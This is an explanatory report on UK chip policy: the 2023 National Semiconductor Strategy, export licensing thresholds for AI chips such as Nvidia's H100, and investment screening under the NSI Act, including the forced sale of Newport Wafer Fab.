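# UK export controls, the 2023 National Semiconductor Strategy and the debate on controlling AI compute

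## What did the 2023 National Semiconductor Strategy say about supply and security?

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the National Semiconductor Strategy, the UK government's 20-year plan for the country's computer-chip industry, on 19 May 2023. The strategy includes two legal tools for protecting national security. Export controls require a government licence for certain goods, software or technology to leave the country. Investment screening lets the government review company and asset purchases for national security risks. Neither tool governs how people in the UK use computing power they already have, for example to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The strategy contains no rules on such use, but researchers and think tanks have proposed some separately.

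### Chips and the UK's part in making them

A semiconductor is a material, most often silicon, that conducts electricity better than glass but worse than copper. Engineers add impurities to it so that it can pass or block a current on command. A transistor is a switch made this way, and an advanced chip the size of a postage stamp can hold 60 billion of them. Logic chips process information, while other chips store it, manage power or handle radio signals. One type of advanced modern car has about 3,800 distinct semiconductor components, according to DSIT's *National semiconductor strategy* (2023).

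A design company draws up a chip's circuit with specialist software. A factory then etches and deposits the design on a wafer, a thin disc of material, and another plant cuts up the wafer and tests and packages the chips. Few firms can afford a factory, since a state-of-the-art one for silicon can cost over £18 billion. East Asian governments offered subsidies to companies that would build there, and the region had a highly skilled workforce. In 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the finest class of logic chip, below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the other 8%. Capacity across all kinds of chip was less concentrated, with 20% in Taiwan, 19% in South Korea, 17% in Japan and 16% in China.

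The UK has about 25 semiconductor manufacturing sites, and its few silicon plants mostly use older technology. It is stronger in chip design and compound semiconductors, and university research supports both. Over 110 companies design chips or the reusable blocks of intellectual property (IP) that go into them. The best known is Arm, in Cambridge, whose processor designs went into 29.2 billion chips shipped in 2021. Compound semiconductors are made of two or more elements, such as gallium nitride, and suit power, radio and defence electronics better than silicon does. A cluster of firms in South Wales works on them, including the wafer maker IQE.

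### Objectives and money

DSIT set three objectives: to grow the domestic sector, to reduce the risk of supply disruption, and to protect national security. It committed up to £200 million over 2023–25 and up to £1 billion over the decade. Most of the spending plans support growth, through research grants, skills, a start-up incubator, and access to design tools and prototyping. Some of the £1 billion was also to pay for joint projects with other countries. In April 2024 Saqib Bhatti, then a DSIT minister, told Parliament that the government was on track to invest £240 million by April 2025, more than the original £200 million ceiling. His answer is republished on the website Parallel Parliament, in *Semiconductors* (2024).

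The size of the funding drew the most criticism. Chatham House's *The balancing act for the UK's semiconductor strategy* (2023) compares the £1 billion with nearly $53 billion in the United States and €43 billion in the European Union. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reported in 2024 that some industries were worried about the funding. A later report on the sector by the trade body techUK described other countries' schemes as "far more competitive" than the UK's.

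The government answered that American and European money goes largely to kinds of factories the UK does not plan to build. Writing as DSIT officials, Ignatuschtschenko and Chalmers (2024) argued in *Building foundations for the future* that the UK would deepen its existing advantages while tens of billions went to leading-edge manufacturing abroad. Paul Scully, the technology minister at the launch, likewise spoke of building on "core strengths" in Foundation for Science and Technology's *Securing the UK semiconductor industry*. This is a fair reply to comparisons of total funding, but it does not address the complaint about pace, which lasted longer. techUK's *The National Semiconductor Strategy* initially welcomed the plan but warned that the next steps would decide whether it succeeded. The trade body was still asking for faster implementation in ITPro's *Trade body urges UK government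 to speed up National Semiconductor Strategy*, and Policy@Manchester (2026) called for "a faster funding rollout" almost three years after the strategy's publication.

Ministers have since conceded part of the point. In her foreword to DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, described earlier support for the sector as "individually strong but fragmented activities". The plan brings together over £1.1 billion of public and private investment for AI hardware, including £750 million for one supercomputer.

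### Supply chains

Chapter 8 of the strategy rejects self-sufficiency in chips. DSIT cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that self-sufficient supply chains in every region would have needed at least $1 trillion of extra upfront investment and raised chip prices by 35% to 65%. Chips also come in too many kinds for any one country to make them all. Industry advisers told the department that advanced silicon factories in the UK would not materially improve resilience. This is plausible because most chips enter the country already inside finished goods or modules, so a British factory would do little for a carmaker when the chip shortage affects a part it buys from abroad.

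Carmakers bore 80% of an estimated $125 billion in lost sales during the chip shortage that began in the COVID-19 pandemic, although the car industry accounts for only a tenth of global chip sales. Many buyers of components did not know which chips their suppliers depended on.

DSIT divided its response according to who would be affected by a future chip shortage. In economic sectors such as cars and consumer electronics, it held companies primarily responsible for securing their own chips. To help them, the government promised to publish guidance on stockpiling, supply-chain transparency and using fewer different components, and to set up a forum with industry to identify the most vulnerable sectors.

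Critical sectors are those in which a chip shortage could put lives or national security at risk: essential services, healthcare, defence and the rest of the critical national infrastructure. The government took more responsibility for these sectors, promising a crisis and contingency planning exercise with them and the manufacturers that supply them. It also said it would study whether UK plants could make chips in low volumes for critical infrastructure. The guidance, the forum and the exercise were all due within six to twelve months, which meant by May 2024 at the latest.

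For everything else, the plan relied on other governments. DSIT wanted like-minded countries to agree, through the G7 and other routes, a common approach that would make supply chains more transparent and let governments re-prioritise supply in a severe shock.

Chatham House found two weaknesses in this. The UK would keep relying on Taiwan for high-performance chips for the foreseeable future, and its new agreements with Japan and the G7 lacked specifics on how partners would share risks. DSIT did not deny the dependence, but argued that real resilience needs factories in more places, which takes years and international action, and that the new diplomatic structures could meanwhile coordinate the response to a disruption. That is a reason to build the structures, but it does not answer the second criticism, because coordination in a crisis is much harder if partners have not agreed beforehand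 who gets chips first.

The diplomatic promises have the clearest record of delivery. According to Parallel Parliament's *Semiconductors* (2023), by the end of 2023 the UK had announced partnerships with the United States and Japan and was working with other governments in an informal semiconductor network at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A partnership with South Korea followed. The UK also joined the EU Chips Joint Undertaking, which funds collaborative research, with up to £35 million to support its participation, according to Ignatuschtschenko and Chalmers.

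There is much less evidence of action on the domestic promises. Parallel Parliament's *Semiconductors* (2026) records that on 20 January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, answered a question about reliance on chip suppliers in the Indo-Pacific by citing the government's industrial strategy and its work in the OECD and G7. Parallel Parliament also records his answer of 1 April to a question about memory chip shortages, in which he added that officials regularly talk to industry about vulnerabilities. He mentioned no guidance, forum or exercise in either answer, and the guidance does not seem to have been published.

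Omission from two short answers is weak evidence, and some of the work may have happened under other names. Viscount Camrose, then a DSIT minister, told the House of Lords that the government was looking at "all scenarios and contingency planning" for a disruption around Taiwan, in an exchange that Lord Alton reproduces on his website. The UK government's *Critical imports and supply chains strategy* (2024) covers essential imports in general. In an answer on Parallel Parliament that year, a minister cited it as evidence of a growing ability to forecast supply shocks. The government did set up a Semiconductor Advisory Panel of officials, companies and academics, whose remit includes safeguarding the UK against supply disruption, according to DSIT's *Semiconductor Advisory Panel*. The panel may therefore do some of the forum's job, although the strategy promised them as separate bodies.

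### Security

Chapter 9 deals with two risks. The first is that a hostile state might acquire sensitive UK chip companies or technology and use them to build up its armed forces. The second is that chips in everyday and critical systems might have accidental or deliberate flaws that let attackers in.

Flaws in hardware are hard to repair once a chip is in use. The Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities of 2018 let attackers read data that the processor should have protected, and fixing them fully required new hardware. Chip companies have little commercial reason to spend money preventing such flaws. DSIT quotes research in which industry leaders said that companies tend to prioritise hardware security only when regulation requires it.

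The government's main answer was Digital Security by Design, a research programme that began in 2019 and built on work at the University of Cambridge. The underlying technology, CHERI, adds features to a processor so that the hardware limits which parts of memory each piece of software can reach. A very common class of security bug occurs when a program accesses memory outside its own. Arm built a prototype chip and test board, Morello, to try out the technology. DSIT wrote in the strategy that the programme's technology would block attacks on at least 70% of current vulnerabilities without rewriting "trillions of lines of existing code".

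Both halves of that claim look optimistic beside the *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) from UKRI, the UK's public research funder, published after the programme ended. The evaluators put memory-safety bugs at around 70% of reported vulnerabilities and wrote that the technology can mitigate 70% of the known ones. Together, these figures imply that it can mitigate about half of all vulnerabilities. As for existing code, the original plan was for Arm to adopt CHERI in a standard design, from which it would spread to mobile phones. The evaluators judged this unlikely in the medium term because updating phone software is prohibitively difficult unless a major supplier demands it. They expected the technology to reach the market in small embedded processors instead. In July 2025 no product using it was on sale, although three companies had announced processors.

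As promised, DSIT went on supporting the programme's growth until its planned end in 2025. UKRI lists £13.5 million added to the original £70 million of public money, and £270 million of industry co-investment. Smaller schemes followed, including one in which DSIT offers up to £3 million to companies developing CHERI chips and up to £1.5 million for a contractor to find the first customers, according to *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025). PA Consulting took on the search for customers, and by March 2026 it had looked at seven sectors and identified six near-term uses, according to Ravishankar's *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (2026). The AI hardware plan of June 2026 added an £18 million research programme on hardware security, meant to close the same gap between the laboratory and commercial products. The strategy also promised that minimum security rules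 for consumer devices would take effect in April 2024, and manufacturers of smart devices now have legal duties under them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CHERI Security Hardware Program Essential to UK Security, Says Government*. The government has largely kept its main hardware promises, but the safer chips they were meant to produce have barely begun to arrive.

DSIT listed three tools against hostile acquisition. The mildest is the Research Collaboration Advice Team, which advises universities on the security risks of working with foreign partners but cannot forbid anything. It had 15 staff in 2023 and, by its own count, had dealt with over 130 institutions by then. DSIT promised to keep supporting the team, which was still offering its service in March 2026 (Research Collaboration Advice Team, 2026).

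The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (the NSI Act) is far stronger, because it lets ministers block a purchase or attach conditions to it. DSIT said it was most worried about compound semiconductors, anything made explicitly for UK defence, and UK research that could become a building block for harmful uses. Chatham House saw a conflict with the growth objective. A government that cannot offer large subsidies needs private investors, and foreign ones may stay away if they fear that ministers will block their deals. DSIT replied that it decides case by case, whatever the buyer's nationality, and had cleared more chip deals than it had stopped or restricted. It also promised clearer guidance on which parts of the sector it considers sensitive, and a review of the legal definitions that decide which deals buyers must report. DSIT's *Semiconductor Sector Study 2026* (2026) has since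 reported that grants and fundraising rose by 16% to £1.73 billion among the companies it tracks. But that total mixes public grants with private capital, so it is weak evidence of whether foreign buyers have been put off.

DSIT was at its most cautious in the strategy on export controls. It accepted that a foreign military could benefit from chips, designs, software or know-how exported from the UK, but it also noted that UK chip companies, especially design firms, depend heavily on exports. It considered the existing regime robust. Since 2022 the government had been able to stop an export intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo, even if the item was not on a control list. DSIT acknowledged only that technology might have outpaced the rules in "a small number of applications".

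In the strategy, DSIT committed only to work with businesses to assess the export control regime and "how it could be ...", with a deadline of six to twelve months for that assessment. It did not promise a new control, or name a chip, performance threshold or destination for one. The United States had restricted sales of certain high-end chips to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands had introduced similar controls in March 2023. DSIT described both moves but did not undertake to follow either, and the UK did not start adding its own control entries for chip technology until 2024.

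## Which chips need a UK export licence, and are AI chips among them?

Powerful AI chips have needed a licence for export from the UK since 1 April 2024, whatever the destination. The same rules cover computers that contain such chips and much of the know-how for designing them. Most other chips can be exported without a licence, unless the government objects to what the buyer plans to do with them. The 2024 rules identify AI chips by how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. By the usual calculation, Nvidia's H100 meets that test but its older A100 does not. In November 2026 the government put new regulations on advanced computing before Parliament, so the 2024 limits may already be out of date.

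### Two routes to a licence requirement

The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) handles applications for export licences. It works under the Export Control Act 2002 and the Export Control Order 2008, according to the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls 2025*.

An item usually needs an export licence because it is on a control list. Each entry on a list is numbered and defines an item by its technical properties, and exporters check their own products against it. Exporting a listed item without the correct licence is a criminal offence, according to the UK government's *UK strategic export controls*. The lists also include software and "technology", meaning the specific information needed to develop, make or use a product, so an engineer who emails a controlled chip design abroad is exporting it.

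Most entries on the UK list come from the multilateral export control regimes, groups of governments that agree common lists. The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) routinely updates it to match theirs, as its *NTE 2025/06* (2025) explains. The most important regime for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use items (civilian products that also have military or security uses). Its list has long included some specialised chips, such as those built for extreme temperatures and certain high-power microwave chips, often made of gallium nitride. Ordinary processors for phones and cars are generally not on the list.

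An end-use control can require a licence for an unlisted item because of how it will be used. One such control concerns weapons of mass destruction. Another concerns military use in embargoed countries and has applied to China since 2022. An AI chip too slow to be listed can therefore still need a licence if it is going to a Chinese military laboratory. The government has since announced a parallel system for goods and technology under sanctions, starting on 13 May 2026, according to Akin Gump's *UK Introduces Sanctions End‑Use Controls* (2026).

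Exporters who need a licence can sometimes register to use an open general licence instead of applying for their own. This is a standing permission for exports that meet its conditions on items, destinations and end users. For exports that don't meet those conditions, they can apply for a Standard Individual Export Licence, according to the UK government's *Prohibited and restricted* (2026).

ECJU has recently consolidated its open general licences for dual-use items and added South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and the British Overseas Territories as permitted destinations. South Korea belongs to all the main multilateral export control regimes and the other three countries belong to none, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*. A company exporting AI chips would still have to check that the consolidated licence includes the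 chips' control entry.

### From three UK entries to the 500 series

The UK first added its own entries for advanced chips through the *Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, made on 7 March 2024 and in force from 1 April. Cooley's *UK Introduces Export Controls for Emerging Technologies* (2024) says ECJU announced them on 12 March. The regulations added three entries to the national list: PL9013 for electronics, PL9014 for computers and PL9015 for materials processing. All three apply to exports to any destination.

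Only a small part of these entries covers AI chips, and much of the rest concerns quantum computing. PL9014 covers quantum computers with 34 or more working qubits, the basic units of quantum information, if their error rates are low enough. The error threshold rises with the number of qubits, and computers with 2,000 or more are covered at any error rate. PL9013 includes the refrigeration these machines need and chips designed to run at −268.65°C or below.

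Other parts of PL9013 cover chipmaking, including some machines for dry etching, which cuts patterns into a wafer without liquid chemicals. A few items would help someone copy a rival's chip, including a type of electron microscope precise enough to capture images of its circuits, and software that turns those images back into a layout file.

On 16 December 2025 the government deleted all three entries and moved their contents into the main dual-use list, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025). The new numbers belong to the "500 series", the EU's label for emerging technologies not agreed in the multilateral regimes, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Wassenaar members, including Russia, add items by consensus, so new controls on advanced chips are hard to agree there.

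| Item | Entry from April 2024 | Entry from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips, including AI chips | PL9013.a.4 | 3A501a16 |
| Computers containing them | PL9014.a.2 | 4A507 |
| Chips for extreme cold | PL9013.a.1 | 3A501a15 |
| Dry etching equipment | PL9013.a.2 | 3B501k |
| Know-how for the newest transistor type | PL9013.d.2 | 3E505 |
| Quantum computers | PL9014.a.1 | 4A506 |

The UK made the move partly because of Northern Ireland, where the EU's dual-use regulation still applies directly. Similar EU controls took effect there on 15 November 2025, so exporters there would have faced two overlapping sets of rules for the same goods if the UK had kept its national entries. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/29* (2025) gives this duplication as a reason for the change, along with alignment with the EU.

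The same regulations added entries, mostly for chipmaking equipment. These cover lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, and machines that deposit thin films or grow crystal layers. They also cover pellicles for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which are membranes that keep dust off the mask holding the pattern. Another entry covers electronic assemblies with chips that users can reconfigure after purchase.

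Less than a year later, on 23 October 2026, the government gave advance notice that it would amend the list again, changing controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials, in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). It laid the regulations, SI 2026/1150, before Parliament on 3 November. They were due to come into force on 1 December, subject to parliamentary procedure, according to the updated notice republished in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

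ECJU gave no performance figures for chips in either version of the notice, but changes in the EU suggest that the update may have included the AI-chip entry. In September 2026 the European Commission added some advanced computing chips and assemblies to the EU list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The resulting Regulation 2026/2288 took effect on 20 November and added chips to heading 3A501, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). The UK had moved its own AI-chip entry to that heading a year earlier. The UK and the EU were also both implementing the regimes' 2025 reviews. The limits below date from 2024 and may have changed, so exporters should check them against the current list.

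### How the 2024 test works

The 2024 entry covers a chip only if it meets two conditions. It must exchange data with other chips at a total of 600 gigabytes a second or more across all inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding transfers to and from volatile memory. It must also have a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation (the number of binary digits in the values it handles).

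The UK government included a worked example in the regulations, in which a chip has two processors, each capable of 200 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400, so it needs a licence if it also meets the transfer-rate condition. A chip reaches the TPP limit at 375 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Many AI chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so their TPP is about the same at either length. If it differs, the highest value counts.

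The regulations use the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so exporters do not have to measure it themselves. Some chips can run faster by skipping zeros in the data, a feature called sparsity. Manufacturers often advertise this faster speed, but the UK test uses the speed without sparsity. Nvidia advertises the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity, so the figure for the test is about 989 trillion.

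The table applies the test to four Nvidia server chips, using the company's published ratings.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Link to other chips (gigabytes a second) | Meets the 2024 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | No, TPP too low |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No, link too slow |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No, TPP too low |

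The A100's TPP is about a sixth below the limit. The H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, calculates as fast as the H100 but has a slower link. Its total transfer rate is below 600 gigabytes a second, even including its ordinary connection to the host computer. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips are far over both limits, and the B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

These results depend on counting the A100's operations as 16 bits long, which is the usual practice. But the regulations define bit length as the highest of "any input or output", and AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results at 32 bits. Read literally, the definition could double the A100's TPP to nearly 10,000. The H20 could also pass 6,000, because its 8-bit operations are twice as fast as its 16-bit ones and can also produce 32-bit results. The worked example does not show whether this reading is correct,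 so a company exporting either chip would be wise to ask ECJU.

A computer that contains even one listed chip is itself a listed item, so installing an H100 in a server does not avoid the control. The test applies to each chip separately, so four A100s fall outside the AI-chip entry even though their combined TPP is higher than that of one H100. An older entry for powerful computers may still apply to a large machine.

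The United States set a lower limit. Its first rule, in October 2022, also had a transfer-rate condition, and Nvidia responded by selling chips with slower links, such as the H800, in China. In October 2023 the US government dropped that condition and set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips with high performance relative to their area. The A100 and the H800 both exceed the main threshold. The UK wrote its entry five months later but kept the transfer-rate condition, so chips with slower links could still fall outside it.

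### Where the 2024 entries came from

In the 2023 strategy, the government promised to assess by May 2024 how export controls could expand for emerging technologies. The new entries took effect a month before that deadline. Like the strategy's wording, they cover emerging technologies in general, not only semiconductors.

Co-ordination with allies probably determined what went into the entries, and the semiconductor strategy's deadline may have affected when the UK acted. In a notice of 7 November 2025, the Export Control Joint Unit said that changes to these controls would help meet the UK's international commitment to tighten export controls on national security grounds. The government gave almost the same reason for the 2026 update, and neither explanation mentions the strategy. Both concern later amendments, so they are indirect evidence about the 2024 decision. The EU's adoption of similar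 controls in 2025 also suggests that governments were working from a shared list.

### Chip designs and the Arm case

The UK makes few, if any, chips that could meet the AI test, but it has far more to control in chip design. PL9013 covered technology for developing or producing the listed AI chips, and the UK lists define "development" as every stage before production, including design research and layouts. A British company could therefore need a licence to send such a design abroad, even if a factory in Taiwan made the chip.

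ECJU's table of new numbers lists no separate replacement for that part of PL9013. The main dual-use list already has a general entry for technology related to listed electronics, and that entry probably replaced it.

Licensing affected British chip designs even before 2024. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell Alibaba its most advanced server processor designs, the Neoverse V series. Arm had concluded that the US and UK governments would not approve the exports. This was Arm's own forecast, not a refusal by ECJU. A licence requirement can therefore stop a sale without any formal decision, because a company that expects a refusal may never apply.

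The Arm case is not an early example of the AI-chip control, because PL9013 did not yet exist and server processors of this kind have a TPP far below 6,000. Any UK licence requirement must have come from older rules. A different entry in the 2024 regulations is more relevant to Arm's newest work. It covers technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. The most advanced factories are moving to this structure, and the entry has no performance threshold.

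The regulations exempt process design kits, the software tools a chip manufacturer supplies so that designs will work in its factory. Without that exemption, a manufacturer could need a licence to give these kits to foreign customers.

### US-designed chips and remote use

Most AI chips in British data centres are American designs, and US export law still applies to them after they arrive. The US requires a licence to re-export an advanced chip from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a foreign country, if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of a group of countries that includes China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes this requirement as already in force.

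US law can therefore apply where UK export control does not. If a data centre in London sells its used H100s to the British subsidiary of a Chinese company, it needs no UK export licence, because the chips stay in the country, but it does need a US licence. The same is true of the A100, which is over the US threshold.

The two countries also differ on destinations. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It exempted chips going to companies with US headquarters or a US parent, provided they meet reporting requirements. ECJU had made exports to Singapore easier by adding the country to its consolidated open general licence. That licence does not remove the need for US permission, whichever items it covers.

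Neither the chip entry nor the computer entry settles whether a foreign customer may rent an AI chip located in the UK. The 2024 rules prohibit the unlicensed export or electronic transfer of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents computing time over the internet sends data and receives results, but the chip stays in the UK.

A rental could still involve a controlled transfer of information. PL9014 also covered technology for the "use" of computers containing listed chips, and the UK lists define "use" to include operation, installation and maintenance. An operator might need a licence to send a foreign customer detailed technical instructions for running such a computer, even if it needed none to rent out the computing time. The US government added remote access to its export rules in November 2026, but ECJU mentioned no equivalent in its notices that autumn.

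## How does UK investment screening work, and why was the Newport Wafer Fab purchase undone?

Ministers can use the NSI Act to block a purchase, attach conditions to it, or reverse it after completion. In November 2022 Grant Shapps, then business secretary, used the Act to make the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia sell Newport Wafer Fab, a factory in South Wales it had taken over 16 months earlier. His reasons concerned compound semiconductors, which the factory was not making at the time.

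Unlike export licensing, the Act can apply even if nothing leaves the country. A foreign owner can decide what a British factory makes, close it, or learn from its engineers, and much of this needs no export licence. Both laws can apply to the same company. A Chinese-owned firm in Wales, for example, would still need a licence to send a controlled chip design to its parent.

### From a deal to a final order

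The process starts with a trigger event, the Act's term for a buyer gaining control. A buyer gains control of a company when the buyer's shareholding rises above 25%, rises above 50%, or reaches 75%, under the provisions quoted in the High Court's *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). Voting rights that let the buyer pass or block company resolutions also count, as does material influence over the company's policy. The Act also covers assets, including intellectual property, so a university can cause a trigger event by licensing a chip patent.

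In 17 sensitive sectors, buyers must notify the government of most share purchases that cross these thresholds and wait for approval. The UK government's *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021) defines the sectors, which include defence, artificial intelligence, advanced materials and computing hardware. A deal completed without approval has no legal effect unless the government later validates it. Completing such a deal is also an offence, but the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) records 60 such offences in a year and no penalties. Officials only asked the companies to show that it would not happen again.

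Officials have 30 working days after accepting a notification to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment. The government can also call in deals that nobody notified, in any sector, if it reasonably suspects a risk to national security. It must normally do so within six months of learning of the deal and within five years of the deal itself. The Act took effect on 4 January 2022, but a transitional rule extends the power to deals made since 12 November 2020, the day after ministers introduced the bill. Without that rule, the government could not have used the Act against the Newport purchase.

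The assessment lasts up to 30 working days. The government can add 45 more, and any further extension needs the buyer's agreement. Time spent waiting for information the government has demanded does not count. The minister then either lets the deal stand or makes a legally binding final order. To make an order, the minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the deal has created or would create a risk to national security. The minister must also consider what the parties have said, and reasonably judge the order necessary and proportionate. Breaking an order can lead to five years in prison, or to a fine of £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher.

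A buyer can challenge an order in the High Court, normally within 28 days. Judges ask whether the minister acted lawfully, rationally and by a fair procedure, but do not decide for themselves whether the deal was dangerous. The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out this limit soon after the Newport decision, in *Reflections on the UK Government's Decision to Unwind Nexperia's Acquisition*.

### The Newport purchase

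Newport Wafer Fab was Britain's biggest chip factory, with more than 500 employees, but had struggled for years. It made silicon power chips, which control electric current in cars and other equipment. It also had compound semiconductor facilities until its former German owner moved them to the EU after the Brexit referendum, according to the Centre for European Reform's *The UK needs a chips strategy* (2022).

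Nexperia is based in the Netherlands and grew out of Philips, the Dutch electronics company. It makes over 100 billion simple chips a year. Its parent is Wingtech, a Chinese company listed in Shanghai. Nexperia took a 14% stake in the Newport factory and two seats on its board in March 2021, then bought the remaining 86% on 5 July. The second purchase crossed all three share thresholds. It cost about £63 million, according to a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post, *UK blocks Chinese-led buyout of Newport Wafer Fab over national security concerns*.

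The government at first let the deal stand. Nexperia (2022) said that the business department and the prime minister's National Security Adviser had each carried out a security review and found no substantive reason to block the purchase, but Morrison Foerster describes the same period as a series of decisions not to investigate or to delay. Neither review was a clearance under the NSI Act. The Act allows only one call-in for each trigger event, so an earlier assessment under it would have ruled out another.

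Political pressure grew in the meantime. The House of Commons foreign affairs committee described the deal as "sovereignty for sale", and in April 2022 members of the US Congress asked the president to press the UK government to intervene. Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, called in the deal for review in May 2022, about six weeks before his power to do so expired. Nexperia says it found out from news reports. The government then postponed its decision three times, in a year when the UK had three prime ministers.

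Shapps made the final order on 16 November 2022. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022) describes two risks that he saw. The first was that compound semiconductor work might return to the site, and that the resulting technology and know-how could be used to "undermine UK capabilities". The second was that the site could give its owner access to expertise in the nearby cluster of compound semiconductor firms and research centres in South Wales, and that the site's links with the cluster might keep the cluster out of future national security projects. Shapps ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory, which would have left it with no more than its original stake.

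### Was it a security decision?

Nexperia called the order disproportionate. It had offered not to do the compound semiconductor work that worried the government, and to give officials direct control and a role in managing the site. It complained that ministers never discussed these offers or visited the factory. It also said it had rescued a failing company, repaid its taxpayer loans and agreed to spend more than £80 million on equipment.

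The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, argued that ministers were using a security law for industrial policy. In its view, the factory had no technology that China lacked, and if the worry was technology transfer, an order so long after the purchase came too late. It considered both of the risks Shapps cited speculative. The government was funding compound semiconductors and evidently wanted Newport to support that effort, but nobody could be sure that the next owner would.

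The government's case is that a Chinese owner could have used local staff to restart Newport's work on compound semiconductors, a British strength with military uses, and later taken the results elsewhere. This also answers the complaint about timing, since knowledge that does not yet exist cannot already have leaked. But Shapps gave critics some support when he defended the order in Parliament, because he raised industrial concerns as much as security ones. According to Morrison Foerster, he seemed to regret that the factory now made chips only for Nexperia, and spoke of maintaining "the entire supply chain".

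Nexperia's offer to stay out of compound semiconductors is the best test of the two views. Keeping that promise would have removed the first risk, but ministers could still reasonably have refused the offer, because the promise would have been hard to police for decades and would have done little about the factory's links with its neighbours. The promise would also have kept compound semiconductors out of the country's largest chip factory for as long as Nexperia owned it, which suited neither the security officials nor the people planning an industry in South Wales. The published reasons are too brief to show which consideration was decisive.

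### The sale to Vishay

Nexperia said it would fight the order in court, but it sold the factory before a court ruled. The first judgment on a final order came only in November 2024, in a case about the broadband company Upp.

On 8 November 2023 Nexperia agreed to sell the whole factory, including its original 14%, to the American chipmaker Vishay. Vishay announced a price of $177 million (about £144 million at the time). That is close to the reported £63 million purchase price plus the £80 million Nexperia said it had agreed to spend on equipment. Nexperia therefore probably did not make a large profit on the forced sale, and the repaid loans may have turned it into a loss.

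The sale to Vishay, an American company, was also a trigger event. The government allowed it on one condition: Vishay must tell ministers before it lets any third party use part of the site (Cabinet Office, *Acquisition of Neptune 6 Ltd by Siliconix Inc*, 2024). The stated risk was again that outsiders might gain access to sensitive knowledge about compound semiconductors.

Vishay completed the purchase in March 2024 and a year later announced a £250 million investment to make silicon carbide chips at Newport. Silicon carbide is a compound semiconductor used in electric vehicles, so compound semiconductor work is returning to the site, as Shapps had thought it might, but under a different owner. This weakens the Centre for European Reform's warning about the next owner, though it fits its suspicion that the government wanted an industrial result.

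In September 2025, the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia's decisions because ministers feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe. China then restricted exports of Nexperia's chips, carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch government suspended its powers in November. These events cannot have influenced the UK order, which was made three years earlier. They make it more believable that a Chinese parent might move know-how abroad, but they are not evidence of a risk to compound semiconductor work in Wales, because the Dutch dispute was about the management of the whole company and Europe's supply of basic chips.

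### Other chip deals

Few deals meet serious resistance. The government called in 56 deals in the year to March 2025, the regime's third full year, and 60 the next year, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). In the latest year, it cleared 95.6% of the notifications it reviewed without calling them in, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). The table combines the Cabinet Office's and Travers Smith's figures with the final orders listed in A&O Shearman's *Business as usual* and the count of blocked deals in RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*.

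| Year to 31 March | Notifications | Final orders | Deals blocked or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 865 | 15 | 5 |
| 2024 | 906 | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1,143 | 17 | 1 |
| 2026 | 1,324 | 9 | 1 |

Chips are a small part of the caseload, but five of the seven deals that ministers blocked or reversed concerned chip technology. In all five, the buyer came from China or Hong Kong or had Chinese owners. Newport was one of them. In July 2022 Kwarteng stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its SCAMP vision sensors, camera chips that process images themselves, to a Beijing company. In August he blocked the sale of Pulsic, which makes chip-design software in Bristol. In December Shapps blocked a Shanghai company from buying HiLight Research, which designs chips for optical communications.

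The fifth case, Future Technology Devices International (FTDI), shows that the Act can apply to purchases made before it took effect. The Glasgow-registered company designs chips for USB connections. Its research takes place in Singapore and its manufacturing in Asia and the United States. Chinese funds run by JAC Capital, a state-backed investment firm, bought 80.2% of FTDI on 7 December 2021, four weeks before the Act took effect. Officials first looked at FTDI in 2022 because of a different Chinese bid, which failed, and closed the file. The head of the government's Investment Security Unit learned of the earlier purchase only on 23 May 2023. The government called in the purchase on 22 November, the last day of the six-month period that began when the unit's head learned of it.

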